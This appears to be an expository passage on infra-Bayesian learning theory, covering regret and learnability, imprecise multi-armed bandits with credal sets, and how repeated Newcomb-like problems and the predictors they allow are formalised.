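To learn in this framework, an agent must come to do nearly as well as if it had known the right hypothesis from the start. Kosoy and Appel define a policy's regret on a hypothesis as the gap between the policy's worst-case value and the highest worst-case value of any policy. A class of hypotheses is learnable if some way of choosing policies makes the regret on every member shrink to zero as the agent gives more and more weight to the distant future. They prove that if a class is learnable, an agent that starts with a positive weight on each member and maximises its score will learn it.

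Some hypotheses give the agent nothing to learn. If a coin has an unknown but fixed bias, an agent that bets on the side that has come up more often will eventually do well whatever the bias is. If the bias may change before every toss, past tosses don't help in the worst case, and no betting strategy can guarantee a gain.

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies a single repeated choice. Each hypothesis assigns a credal set over outcomes to each arm, and the aim is an algorithm whose expected regret stays below a known bound for every hypothesis in a class. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) continues this line of work. Newcomb's problem fits the format if each arm is a policy for a whole episode and the predictor forecasts each episode separately. The number of arms is then the number of policies, which grows very quickly with episode length.

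*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* compares this problem with smoothed online learning, where an adversary may choose only distributions from a known credal set that are not too concentrated. Learning there can be computationally efficient if the learner has access to a procedure that finds the best hypothesis for given data. In the bandit problem, the agent has to learn the credal set, but it meets a lower standard by matching only the worst-case value of the true hypothesis. In the bandit with intervals, an agent that always pulls the second arm meets this standard of 0.4 a round. If the arms yield 0.7 and 0.5, its regret against the best arm in hindsight would be 0.2 a round.

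Brittany Gelb's sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* applies learning theory more directly to Newcomb's problem and its relatives, with an agent that faces the same problem repeatedly. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, part of the sequence, covers the opaque, transparent and noisy versions, along with counterfactual mugging. It replaces probability distributions with contributions, which, like semimeasures, may sum to less than one. If the agent minimises losses, missing probability adds no loss, so it can serve the same purpose as Nirvana. The main theorem gives a sufficient condition for the infra-Bayesian agent's policy to approximate the optimal one.

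These results do not cover a predictor that rewards only agents that would one-box in every round forever. Kosoy and Appel require that changes to the policy in the distant future have little effect on the present, and they use this condition to prove that an optimal policy exists. The condition allows a predictor that fills the box if it expects one-boxing for the next hundred rounds, but excludes one that fills it only if it expects one-boxing forever. No agent could learn to deal with every predictor of the excluded kind. If one predictor rewards only agents that always one-box and another rewards only agents that never do, the agent's choice in the first round rules out any reward from one of them.
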